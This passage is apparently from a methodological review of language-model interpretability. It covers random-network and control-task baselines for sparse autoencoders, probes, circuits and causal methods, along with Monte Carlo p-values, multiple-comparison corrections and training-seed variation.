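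A partly trained checkpoint has learned something, so comparing it with the final model shows only the effects of later training. The Pythia release includes the weights from before the first training step as well as later checkpoints. If a latent is present early in training, it may reflect something simple, such as which tokens are common.

All of these controls change the network under study, not the explanation method. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead freezes random parts of the SAE, which tests what the SAE learned.

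### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap and colleagues tested whether autointerpretability scores and other common measures of SAE quality can distinguish a trained transformer from a random one. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each size they compared four versions: the trained model, the model at initialisation, a model with all weights re-randomised, and a model with re-randomised blocks but the trained embeddings and unembedding (the matrix that turns the final vector into predictions). A fifth condition was the negative control described earlier, the trained model with random noise in place of its token embeddings.

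They trained separate SAEs for each version on the residual stream, at every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the largest. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of RedPajama, an open collection of training text. Each SAE had 64 latents for each dimension of the activation (49,152 for Pythia-160M) and kept only the 32 most active latents for each token.

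Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write an explanation of each latent, then scored the same model on the fuzzing test. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

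The trained and randomised models had similar scores, far above those of the noise control. Detection scores showed the same pattern. In the largest model, the trained version's fuzzing scores declined in the later layers, where one might expect the most interesting features. The randomised models were also closer to the trained model than to the noise control on measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed activations.

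Researchers often evaluate an SAE by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. This does not work for comparing trained and random models, because a random model predicts text very badly even with its original activations, so the measure is not very informative about its SAE.

Heap and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they repeated the experiment with five random seeds on the smallest model, with dictionaries between 16 and 128 times the size of the activation on Pythia-160M, and with ten times as much training text on two models. They also trained very small SAEs on Pythia-1B, with a dictionary only twice the size of the activation and four active latents per token. These reconstructed the activations much worse, but their autointerpretability scores were similar. The score was thus insensitive both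 to a large drop in SAE quality and to the loss of everything the network had learned.

A sample of 100 latents can still be too small to detect a slight difference. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across latents. The average over 100 latents then has a standard error of 0.015, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.021. A gap smaller than about 0.04 could easily be due to chance. Overlapping scores therefore rule out a large advantage for the trained model, but not a small one.

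### Matching the size of the weights

The model at initialisation was less like the trained model than the other randomised models were. This was clearest in the total activity of the latents in the larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because the weights can change greatly in size during training.

The size of the weights matters because each block adds its output to the residual stream. Small weights produce small updates that keep the stream close to the token's embedding, while large weights can produce updates that overwhelm it. An experimenter who compared the trained model only with the model at initialisation might credit a difference to learned features, although larger random weights would have produced it too.

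Heap and colleagues therefore drew each re-randomised matrix from a Gaussian distribution with the mean m and variance s² of the trained matrix. For a matrix with N entries, the expected sum of the squared entries is

N(m² + s²)

which equals the sum for the trained matrix. The overall size matches, and the arrangement is random.

A trained matrix may have a few extreme entries, or may stretch some directions far more than others, to a degree that a Gaussian matrix with the same mean and variance usually does not. Shuffling the entries of the trained matrix would keep the extreme values but destroy their arrangement. If the trained model outperforms a Gaussian copy but not a shuffled one, a few large weights may be responsible for the difference. Training produced those weights, but most people would not call their effect a learned feature.

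### How structure survives random weights

Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a random transformer yields readable latents. Random layers may preserve structure already in the text, or they may create structure of their own.

The first is easy to see for a single matrix. Suppose that an input x combines many features, of which only a few are active at once:

x = Dz + ε

Here z lists the strengths of the features, most of them zero, each column of D is the direction of one feature, and ε is a little noise. Researchers call this arrangement superposition when there are more features than dimensions. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

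Wx = (WD)z + Wε

Multiplying x by W leaves the list z unchanged, including its zeros. Only the directions change, from the columns of D to the columns of WD. As long as W keeps different directions distinct, an SAE can find the same features in Wx as in x.

Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so Heap and colleagues ran a simulation. They generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed it through a small, random two-layer network. For comparison, they used Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. They then trained SAEs on the inputs and the outputs, and measured how sparse the latents could be at a given reconstruction accuracy.

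Before passing through the random network, the data with real features allowed much sparser descriptions than the noise did. Afterward, the difference was small, because the outputs were fairly sparse whatever the input. Word vectors from GloVe, an older method for representing words as lists of numbers, also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network, as did their Gaussian counterparts. Random layers may therefore add apparent structure as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

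However, sparsity alone does not make a latent readable. In the noise control, the SAEs also learned sparse latents, but the explanations scored near chance. The noise control differs from the trained model only in that a token no longer has a consistent vector, so readable labels depend on that consistency. A randomly initialised embedding is also consistent. It gives the word "papers" an arbitrary vector, but the same one every time, so an SAE can devote a latent to that word.

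### Token entropy as a measure of abstractness

Many of the latents from random models were of this kind. One from the largest model at initialisation was most active on "papers", whether the text concerned abrasive papers, student papers or vehicle papers. Another, from a model with random blocks and trained embeddings, was most active on the token "lat", which occurs in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". A latent from the trained model was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

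Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens. They took the passages that activated a latent most strongly and calculated the share p_t of its total activation that fell on each token t in the vocabulary. The entropy is

H = −Σ_t p_t log p_t

A latent that is active only on the token "papers" has an entropy of zero. A latent whose activity is spread evenly over 16 different tokens has an entropy of 4 bits.

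This measure did separate the models. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. Entropy was mostly lower in the randomised models and did not rise in the same way. It was high throughout in the noise control.

The difference was clearer among individual latents in the largest model. In the randomised models, latents that covered more tokens tended to have lower-scoring explanations. This trend was weaker in the trained model, which also had latents with both high entropy and high scores, meaning that they were active on many different tokens but a single description still covered them. These latents are good candidates for learned features, and the average score did not reveal them.

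High entropy is not evidence of abstraction unless the latent also has a good explanation, since the meaningless latents in the noise control had high entropy too. Even with a good explanation, high entropy can mislead. "Run", "runs" and "running" are different tokens, so a latent that responds to one verb in all its forms has higher entropy than a latent for "papers" without being much more abstract. Conversely, a latent that is active on "bank" only when the word refers to money has an entropy of zero, although it depends on context. Heap and colleagues describe the measure as preliminary and do not treat it as a direct measure of abstractness.

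### What a tie between trained and random models means

The random model's latents may not be false discoveries, because their labels may be true. A latent that is active on the word "small" does track that word, because the random network carries the identity of each token forward. The SAE may be describing the activations correctly, just as a saliency map may be correct when it shows a random network responding to the only digit in the image. The dead salmon, by contrast, had no brain activity to find. With the random model, a researcher is mistaken only in concluding that the network learned the feature.

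Suppose a team reports an average fuzzing score of 0.8 for a trained model and concludes that its SAE has found concepts the model learned. If a random copy also averages 0.8, the score doesn't support that conclusion, although the conclusion could still be true.

The tie does not show that the trained model learned nothing, or that the two SAEs found the same latents. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that SAEs miss what training adds. Two sets of latents can have the same average score even if one contains only latents for single words, which are easy to label, and the other includes well-labeled latents for complex ideas. The scores can also tie because they are near the maximum for every model, or because the sample is small.

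A researcher who thinks that a latent for French is learned should compare it with its closest counterpart in the random model, rather than with the average. The researcher can look for this counterpart by, for instance, comparing the activity of latents over the same text. If a latent in the random model is active on nearly the same passages, the network did not need training to make that pattern available. If there is no counterpart, the researcher should repeat the search with several random copies and several SAEs, since one SAE may have missed it.

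### Targets that need more than the tokens

Some earlier comparisons clearly favoured the trained network. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained one SAE on a one-layer transformer and another on the same model with random weights. Many latents from the random model responded to single tokens, such as "file" and "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

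This fits Heap and colleagues' results better than it first appears to. Both teams found single-token latents in random models and something more in the trained model. Bricken and colleagues saw the difference because they read the latents that were not tied to one token, whereas an average score mixes those with the easier single-token latents. Their comparison relies on their own judgement of what makes sense, so it would be stronger evidence if the readers did not know which model a latent came from.

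The other contrary case that Heap and colleagues cite is *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024), in which SAEs from models trained on written records of chess games did better than SAEs from models with random weights. Chess allows a stricter test than labels do, because the researcher knows the true position of every piece. It is also harder for a random network to do well by carrying tokens forward, because whether there is a knight on a given square depends on the whole sequence of moves, including any capture, and usually can't be determined from the latest move.

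*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends testing properties that a linear probe cannot read from the tokens alone. "This text is in French" is a weak target, because single words such as "avec" and "toujours" identify the language. Whether "bank" refers to a river or to money is a better target, because the token is the same in both cases. Random attention layers still mix in information from neighbouring words such as "water" and "loan", so the experimenter still needs to run the control model.

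## Testing the trained model against its controls

Random controls differ from one another, so a single one can mislead. For example, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes an experiment that switched off selected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. The control switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer. In Pythia-1B, the first random set raised the score on a pattern-copying test from 4 to 36 per cent, but eight further sets averaged 8 per cent and ranged from less than 1 to 28 per cent.

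### The Monte Carlo test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a standard statistical procedure for comparing a trained network with many controls:

1. Choose a statistic T that is higher when the explanation fits better, such as a sentiment probe's accuracy on unseen reviews.
2. Run the analysis on the trained network and record the result, T_obs.
3. Build B control models and run the whole analysis on each of them, including training a new probe.
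4. Count the controls that score at least T_obs. Call this number b and compute

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

Suppose the probe's accuracy on the trained network is 0.84, and 3 of 20 controls reach 0.84 or more. Then p = 4/21, or about 0.19, so the trained network's score is not unusual. If no control reached 0.84, p would be 1/21, or about 0.048.

Researchers have to repeat the whole analysis on each control because every choice made in it can raise the score. If they tried five kinds of probe on the trained network and kept the best, they must also try all five on each control and keep the best.

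The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If the null hypothesis is true, the trained network's score is one more draw from the distribution of control scores. With 20 controls there are 21 scores, and the trained network is equally likely to have any rank among them, so it comes first by chance 1 time in 21. More generally, the probability that at most b controls match or beat it is (b + 1)/21, which is the p-value.

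The more obvious formula, b/B, gives p = 0 whenever the trained network comes first. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, calculated how often this formula produces false positives. With 20 controls and a threshold of 0.05, the rate is 2/21, almost twice the threshold. The error is worse when there are many tests. If a geneticist tests 30,000 genes against 1,000 random permutations each, about 30 genes will have p = 0 even if none has any effect. No correction for multiple comparisons can remove them, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

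The test is valid for any number of controls, B, but p cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1). Reaching p = 0.05 therefore requires at least 19 controls.

### Testing several layers at once

Researchers usually test every layer, which makes a false positive more likely. If the tests on BERT's 12 layers were independent, at least one would give a p-value below 0.05 by chance 46 per cent of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure is probably lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

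The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. For any layer to pass, the smallest possible p-value has to be at least this low:

1/(B + 1) ≤ 0.05/12, so B ≥ 239

With 100 controls the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. No layer could pass, however large its advantage.

If running 239 controls takes too much compute, one alternative is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits only the expected share of false positives among the findings. It sorts the 12 p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/12, and counts the k layers with the smallest p-values as findings. With 100 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, and three layers at that value would be enough, because 0.05 × 3/12 is 0.0125. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2019) combined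 this procedure with the added 1 in an early test of which inputs matter to a model. It notes that the guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positively related ones.

The other alternative is to use each network's highest score across the 12 layers as the test statistic, and compare the trained network's maximum with those of the controls. This is a single test, so 19 controls are enough. It works best if the researcher first puts the layers' scores on a common scale, because otherwise a layer on which every network scores well will dominate the comparison.

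### Three probe experiments

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the Monte Carlo test to three probes, each with 100 controls. The scores come from tenfold cross-validation, which trains the probe on nine tenths of the data, tests it on the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every tenth has been used for testing.

The first is the film-review experiment described earlier. The second also compares BERT with re-randomised copies, using 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a collection of labelled news text. At each layer, a logistic regression predicts each token's part of speech, such as noun or verb.

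In the third, a linear regression predicts the latitude and longitude of a place from Pythia-160M's activations on its name. The score is R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the regression accounts for. A perfect prediction gives 1, and always predicting the average location gives 0. Here the controls have random blocks but keep the trained token embeddings.

| Property | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
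|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in BERT | Every layer is far better | No layer is distinguishable from the controls, though the gap widens in later layers |
| Part of speech in BERT | Large advantage over always guessing the commonest label, with a peak in the middle layers | Only the middle layers do better, and by much less |
| Place coordinates in Pythia-160M | R² is about 0.45 from the embeddings alone, far above guessing | Random blocks reduce R² to about 0.38 by the last layer, and the trained blocks do better than that |

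In all three experiments, randomised networks achieve much of the trained network's score, so beating random guessing is not enough to show that an experiment has found something the network learned to compute. For example, "the" is always a determiner, so a probe that can identify the token will label many words correctly even without training in the underlying network. BERT's first and last layers still contain information about parts of speech, but the test gives no evidence that training made it easier to read there.

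The statistical significance of the middle layers' advantage also depends on how one corrects for multiple comparisons. With 100 controls, the advantage could not be significant after a Bonferroni correction over 12 layers, but it would be significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure if at least three layers beat every control.

For the place names, the control tests only the effect of training the blocks. A good deal of geography was readable before the first block, and the trained blocks improved on the random ones. A researcher who compared Pythia's last layer only with guessing might miss this and report that the model builds a map of the world as it processes a name. Some of the 0.45 may also be learned, because the embeddings were trained, and some may need no training, for instance if places in the same country share pieces of words. Controls with random embeddings would separate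 the two.

### Effect size and significance

A p-value measures how surprising a score would be if the trained network were just another control. It does not measure how much better the trained network is. One common measure of effect size expresses the difference in standard deviations of the control scores:

Z = (T_obs − mean of control scores) / (standard deviation of control scores)

In the last layers of Pythia-160M, Z was about 25. If none of 100 controls reached the trained network's score, the p-value would be 0.0099 whether Z was 25 or 4.

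A large Z can also come from a small difference. If randomised copies of a network all score nearly the same, even a slight improvement may be many standard deviations. For example, if the controls' R² had a standard deviation of 0.002, a Z of 25 would be a gain of only 0.05. Similarly, the Z of about 100 for the embeddings against guessing does not mean that they contribute four times as much as the blocks, because the two comparisons have different standard deviations. Researchers should therefore also report the difference from the controls in accuracy or R².

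A high p-value, like those for the sentiment probe, does not mean that two networks are equal either. A confidence interval for the difference would show how large an advantage is consistent with the data.

### Variation between training seeds

The randomness in the Monte Carlo test comes from the controls, while the trained network is fixed. Even 10,000 controls provide no information about how training with a different random seed would have turned out. A low p-value therefore supports the claim that this copy of BERT represents parts of speech better than random networks do, but showing that BERT's training produces such representations requires several trained copies.

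In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguished a model from the procedure that created it, and trained BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. They then measured gender bias in systems that used these models to work out whom a pronoun refers to. For each system, they calculated the correlation between its bias for an occupation and the actual share of women in that occupation. The systems were all about 63 per cent accurate, but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, so a study of one model could have reported almost no bias or a great deal.

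To handle such variation, Sellam and colleagues introduced the Multi-Bootstrap. It randomly resamples both the seeds and the test items with replacement, then recomputes the average result. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much the average would vary with other seeds and items. They used it to compare two ways of reducing bias with pronoun-swapped text, training on it from the start and adding it at the end. Training on it from the start lowered the correlation by 0.064 more than adding it at the end (p = 0.13). Resampling only the seeds would have given p = 0.005, because it treats the 60 occupations in the test as the only ones of interest. Resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053.

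*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides text-generating models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size and 154 checkpoints per run. Probes for seven properties, including parts of speech and sentiment, improved along similar paths across random seeds. At the largest size, two of the ten runs were outliers, with sudden jumps in training error and low final accuracy. A researcher who had trained only one of those two would have drawn the wrong conclusion about models of that size.

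Runs can also differ even when their averages are stable. On multiple-choice questions, the agreement between runs was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that different runs assign to the next token. The runs converged early in training and then diverged. Larger models later converged again, but smaller ones never did. Agreement was less reliable for rare tokens and for content words such as nouns than for common tokens and function words. A feature for a rare topic may therefore be less likely to recur across seeds than one for punctuation, so finding that one is stable does not show that the other is.

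With a suite, researchers can test the effect of training by treating each training run as one observation. For each seed, they build re-randomised copies of the trained network and check whether the trained network scores above the copies' median. If training made no difference, it would do so half the time. Five successes out of five would then happen by chance 1 time in 32 (p = 0.031), while four out of four would give p = 0.063. With ten seeds, nine successes give p = 0.011 and eight give p = 0.055, so two outliers like those in PolyPythias could raise the p-value above 0.05.

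The random seed also matters when making small changes to a finished model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses the spread between fine-tuning runs that differ only in seed as the null distribution for every other comparison. That spread was roughly twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the choice of test questions.

Most developers release only one training run. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges this and points to suites such as Pythia, but most of the available seeds are for small models. When a large model has only one run, researchers can defend claims only about that model.

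### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A circuit is a small subnetwork thought to carry out a particular task, described as a set of connections, or edges, between components such as attention heads. Researchers judge it mainly by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they ablate everything outside it. As with probes, a faithfulness score needs a comparison, since a random subnetwork of the same size might score as well.

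*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested six published circuits. Two were compiled programs, which served as positive controls. Two came from small transformers: the induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern, and the docstring circuit, which predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code. The last two came from GPT-2 small, an open language model from 2019. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name, and the greater-than circuit completes "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

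Three of the tests examine whether a circuit is ideal:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random input.
- Independence: after the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: every edge should matter. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove an edge from that path, and record how much the output changes. An edge of the circuit is unnecessary if removing it makes no more difference than this. Because they test many edges, they apply a Bonferroni correction.

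The compiled programs passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's with little loss of faithfulness.

In the equivalence and independence tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes unless there is enough evidence against it. A small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real flaw, so a failure is stronger evidence that a circuit is flawed than a pass is that it is ideal.

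Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with 100 random circuits from the same model. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90 per cent of random circuits. By a binomial calculation, it must beat at least 96 of the 100 to pass at the 0.05 level. A circuit that loses to 5 per cent of random circuits will pass convincingly once the sample is large enough, because it only has to beat 90 per cent. In the Monte Carlo test, by contrast, adding more controls can eventually reveal even a slight shortfall from first place.

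The test is harder when the random circuits are larger. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30 per cent. So none of the four is an arbitrary part of its network, although none is ideal.

The second flexible test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random one. Removing each of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. But for both GPT-2 circuits, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with those from a similar sentence, but not when they set activations to zero. The damage score thus depended partly on the kind of ablation, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the score alone is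 not enough to judge a circuit.

All the random circuits came from the trained model, so these tests show whether a circuit stands out within that model. To test whether training produced the circuit, a researcher would have to run the circuit search on randomised networks as well.

### When the search returns a different circuit

Shi and colleagues tested circuits that other researchers had already found. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) instead measured how much the circuit changes when the search is repeated. They resampled the input sentences 100 times, with replacement, and searched for a circuit each time. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks, which for two circuits of 100 edges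 each would mean about 72 shared edges.

Changing the method had a larger effect. On the greater-than task in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one setting produced a circuit of 28 edges and another produced a circuit of 10. The two shared only three edges. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of inputs, so faithfulness was no basis for choosing between them. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index over at least 100 resamples is above 0.8.

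Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices together in a preregistered study of the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 returned a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their edges. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about its size and the layers it mainly occupied. Of the two most common statements, one placed the behaviour in the early layers and the other in the late layers. Mahale also found that the circuits' functional agreement was barely better than chance. This is evidence against the explanation that they carry out the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits can do in other experiments.

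This study's comparison with random circuits shows that a control can mislead even when it has the same mix of sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, two searches led to different statements 27 per cent of the time, and two random circuits did so 42 per cent of the time. Across all sizes, the figures were 73 per cent for the search and 68 per cent for the random circuits, which made the search look less consistent than chance. Random circuits of 1,000 edges or more lowered the random average, because each one touches every component of the model and so they all give the same statement. Mahale computed no p-value across the combinations, because they form a grid that the researcher designed and are not independent draws.

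"Seed" means different things in different studies. In Mahale's study, the seed selects the prompts, and changing it made almost no difference. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports overlaps above 0.95 between circuits for image classes across 40 seeds, but these seeds set the random choices in the circuit search, and the classifier stayed the same. Neither result shows whether a newly trained network would contain the same circuit.

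Researchers usually don't know whether a circuit found in GPT-2 small would appear in another training run, as *Position* (2026) points out. It cites a finding by Rivière and Trott that the attention heads most responsible for distinguishing word senses lie in different layers in different training runs. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) shows how to study this with a suite of models, by repeating an analysis of such heads on nine seeds of Pythia-14M at all 154 checkpoints. Matching heads by position will not work if their layer varies between runs, so *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares them by how strongly each token attends to every other token, which can be measured the same way in every run.

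## Separating what the explanation method learned from what the model learned

Randomising a network shows what its training contributed, but explanation methods learn too. A probe learns from labels, an SAE learns from millions of activations, and some causal methods learn which part of an activation to change. Any of these methods may succeed because of what it learned itself rather than what the network learned. To test for this, researchers leave the network unchanged and either give the method something arbitrary to learn or prevent part of the method from learning.

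### Control tasks for probes

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to name each word's part of speech, choosing from 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed. "The" might always count as a verb and "dog" always as a preposition, whatever the sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

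selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with far fewer hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Accuracy on the real task alone is not enough to choose between these probes. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can memorise an arbitrary tag for almost every word, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a similar probe was slightly more accurate with arbitrary labels (93.0 per cent) than with real ones (92.3 per cent). Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help.

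Low selectivity does not prove that the information is missing from the network. On the dependency task, after Hewitt and Liang tuned all the probes for selectivity, a non-linear probe was still the most accurate, at 92.8 per cent compared with 91.0 for the simplest probe. Some of the grammar may therefore be present in a form that the simplest probe can't extract.

Control tasks can also change what we conclude from comparing a trained model with an untrained one. A linear probe was 96.6 per cent accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent accurate on an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. That comparison alone suggests that training added almost nothing. But the probe learned the arbitrary tags better on the untrained network (about 76 per cent) than on ELMo's second layer (about 65 per cent), because individual words were easier to identify there. Hewitt and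 Liang infer that the probe on the second layer could rely less on word identity, so it must have used something that ELMo had learned about context.

### What a control task leaves out

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to subtracting one accuracy from the other, because the two tasks differ in more than their labels. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. Memorising each word's tag is therefore the best strategy for the control task, but it can't solve the real one. The paper instead proposes comparing the network's activations with a version of them that has some information removed.

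A second assumption, that only the probe can be responsible for success on the control task, is wrong because the network also affects accuracy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that replaces the classifier with a learned prompt. It reached 74 per cent on the control task, which would make it the least selective method in the study, although other tests there suggested otherwise. If the method had learned the arbitrary tags without help from the network, it should have been able to learn them from any activations. A network that makes words easy to identify will therefore lower every probe's selectivity.

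*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which avoids the subtraction used to compute selectivity. A probe that memorises the labels requires a longer message, even if it is as accurate as one that doesn't. This measure also requires less probe tuning than selectivity.

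Researchers who use control tasks must choose which shortcut the labels should reward. For parts of speech the shortcut is word identity, but other tasks may have different ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, so that position no longer helps. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

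### Control tasks for causal methods

An intervention seems safer than a probe because it has to change what the model does. But some methods learn their intervention by trial and error on the model's output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction a, of length one, such that swapping the component along it between two inputs changes the output in the desired way. If x is the activation on one input and x′ the activation on the other, the model continues from

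x + (x′ · a − x · a) a

For example, x might come from "The author near the senators", which requires "is", and x′ from "The authors near the senators", which requires "are". DAS adjusts a until the swap makes the model predict "are".

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared DAS with simpler ways of finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks. They measured the effect of a swap as a log odds-ratio. If "is" is ten times as probable as "are" before the swap, and "are" is ten times as probable as "is" after it, the odds have changed by a factor of 100 and the score is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. A swap with no effect scores 0.

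In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, DAS scored 9.95, the direction from a linear probe 3.42, and a random direction 0.01. Arora and colleagues also ran a control task, in which they replaced the outputs with arbitrary words. In a gender agreement task, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give", although a model wouldn't normally predict "dog" after a masculine noun. DAS did well on the control task too, so its higher score on the real task may not mean that it found a much better representation of grammar. Selectivity, here the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task, was 2.48 for DAS and 3.79 for the probe. The probe was more selective than DAS in every model with 160 million parameters or more.

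The probe never sees the model's output during training, so it can't learn to steer towards "dog". The control task keeps the same two groups of inputs and changes only the words the model should produce. DAS's success on this task is therefore consistent with the activations distinguishing masculine from feminine nouns, but it counts against the claim that a large effect shows how the model normally uses the distinction. Arora and colleagues also found that DAS produced an effect in a newly initialised Pythia model.

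### Flexible alignment maps on random networks

DAS can choose only a direction. With more freedom, the method can do nearly all the work. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied causal abstraction, in which a researcher proposes an algorithm and tests whether the network carries it out. The test uses an alignment map φ, an invertible function that is supposed to bring the algorithm's variables out of the activations:

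1. Apply φ to the activation and find the part that should hold the variable.
2. Replace that part with the corresponding part from another input.
3. Apply the inverse of φ and let the network continue.

The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of these swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer with the same variable swapped.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

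- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activation.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

This is possible because φ can act as a lookup table. Every input produces a distinct activation, so φ can identify the input exactly. It can then compute the algorithm's answer after the swap and output an activation that makes the network give that answer. φ therefore implements the algorithm, while the network only has to pass the input along and turn the final activation into a word.

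The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because its fifth condition excludes them, but the experiments do include them. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, and the proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. When φ was an eight-layer neural network, accuracy was at or near 100 per cent on Pythia models with random weights. On the 410-million-parameter model, it was near perfect at every checkpoint, although the model didn't begin to learn the task until around step 3,000. When φ was linear, accuracy rose along with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

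Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify trusting linear maps, even though this contrast makes such maps look trustworthy. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they may have learned some of the task themselves. Restricting φ to linear functions also hides any variable that the network encodes nonlinearly. The dilemma in the paper's title is that there is no principled limit on how flexible φ should be.

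Training may not find a map even when a theorem proves that one exists. In a test with a simpler network, one of the proposed algorithms stayed at about 50 per cent even with the flexible map, probably because the map was still too small. The maps that succeeded on the sentences about names failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training data. Testing on held-out names is therefore an easy safeguard, as is running the same kind of map on randomised copies of the network, which would have shown that the eight-layer map's success did not depend on what the network had learned.

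### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

An SAE has no labels to memorise, so a control task does not suit it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model intact and stopped parts of the SAE from learning. This is the reverse of training an ordinary SAE on a randomised transformer. They used three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
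- Frozen encoder: random directions determine when each latent is active, and only the decoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the decoder's directions can move, but each has to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens each, using activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. Training one SAE took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. The abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

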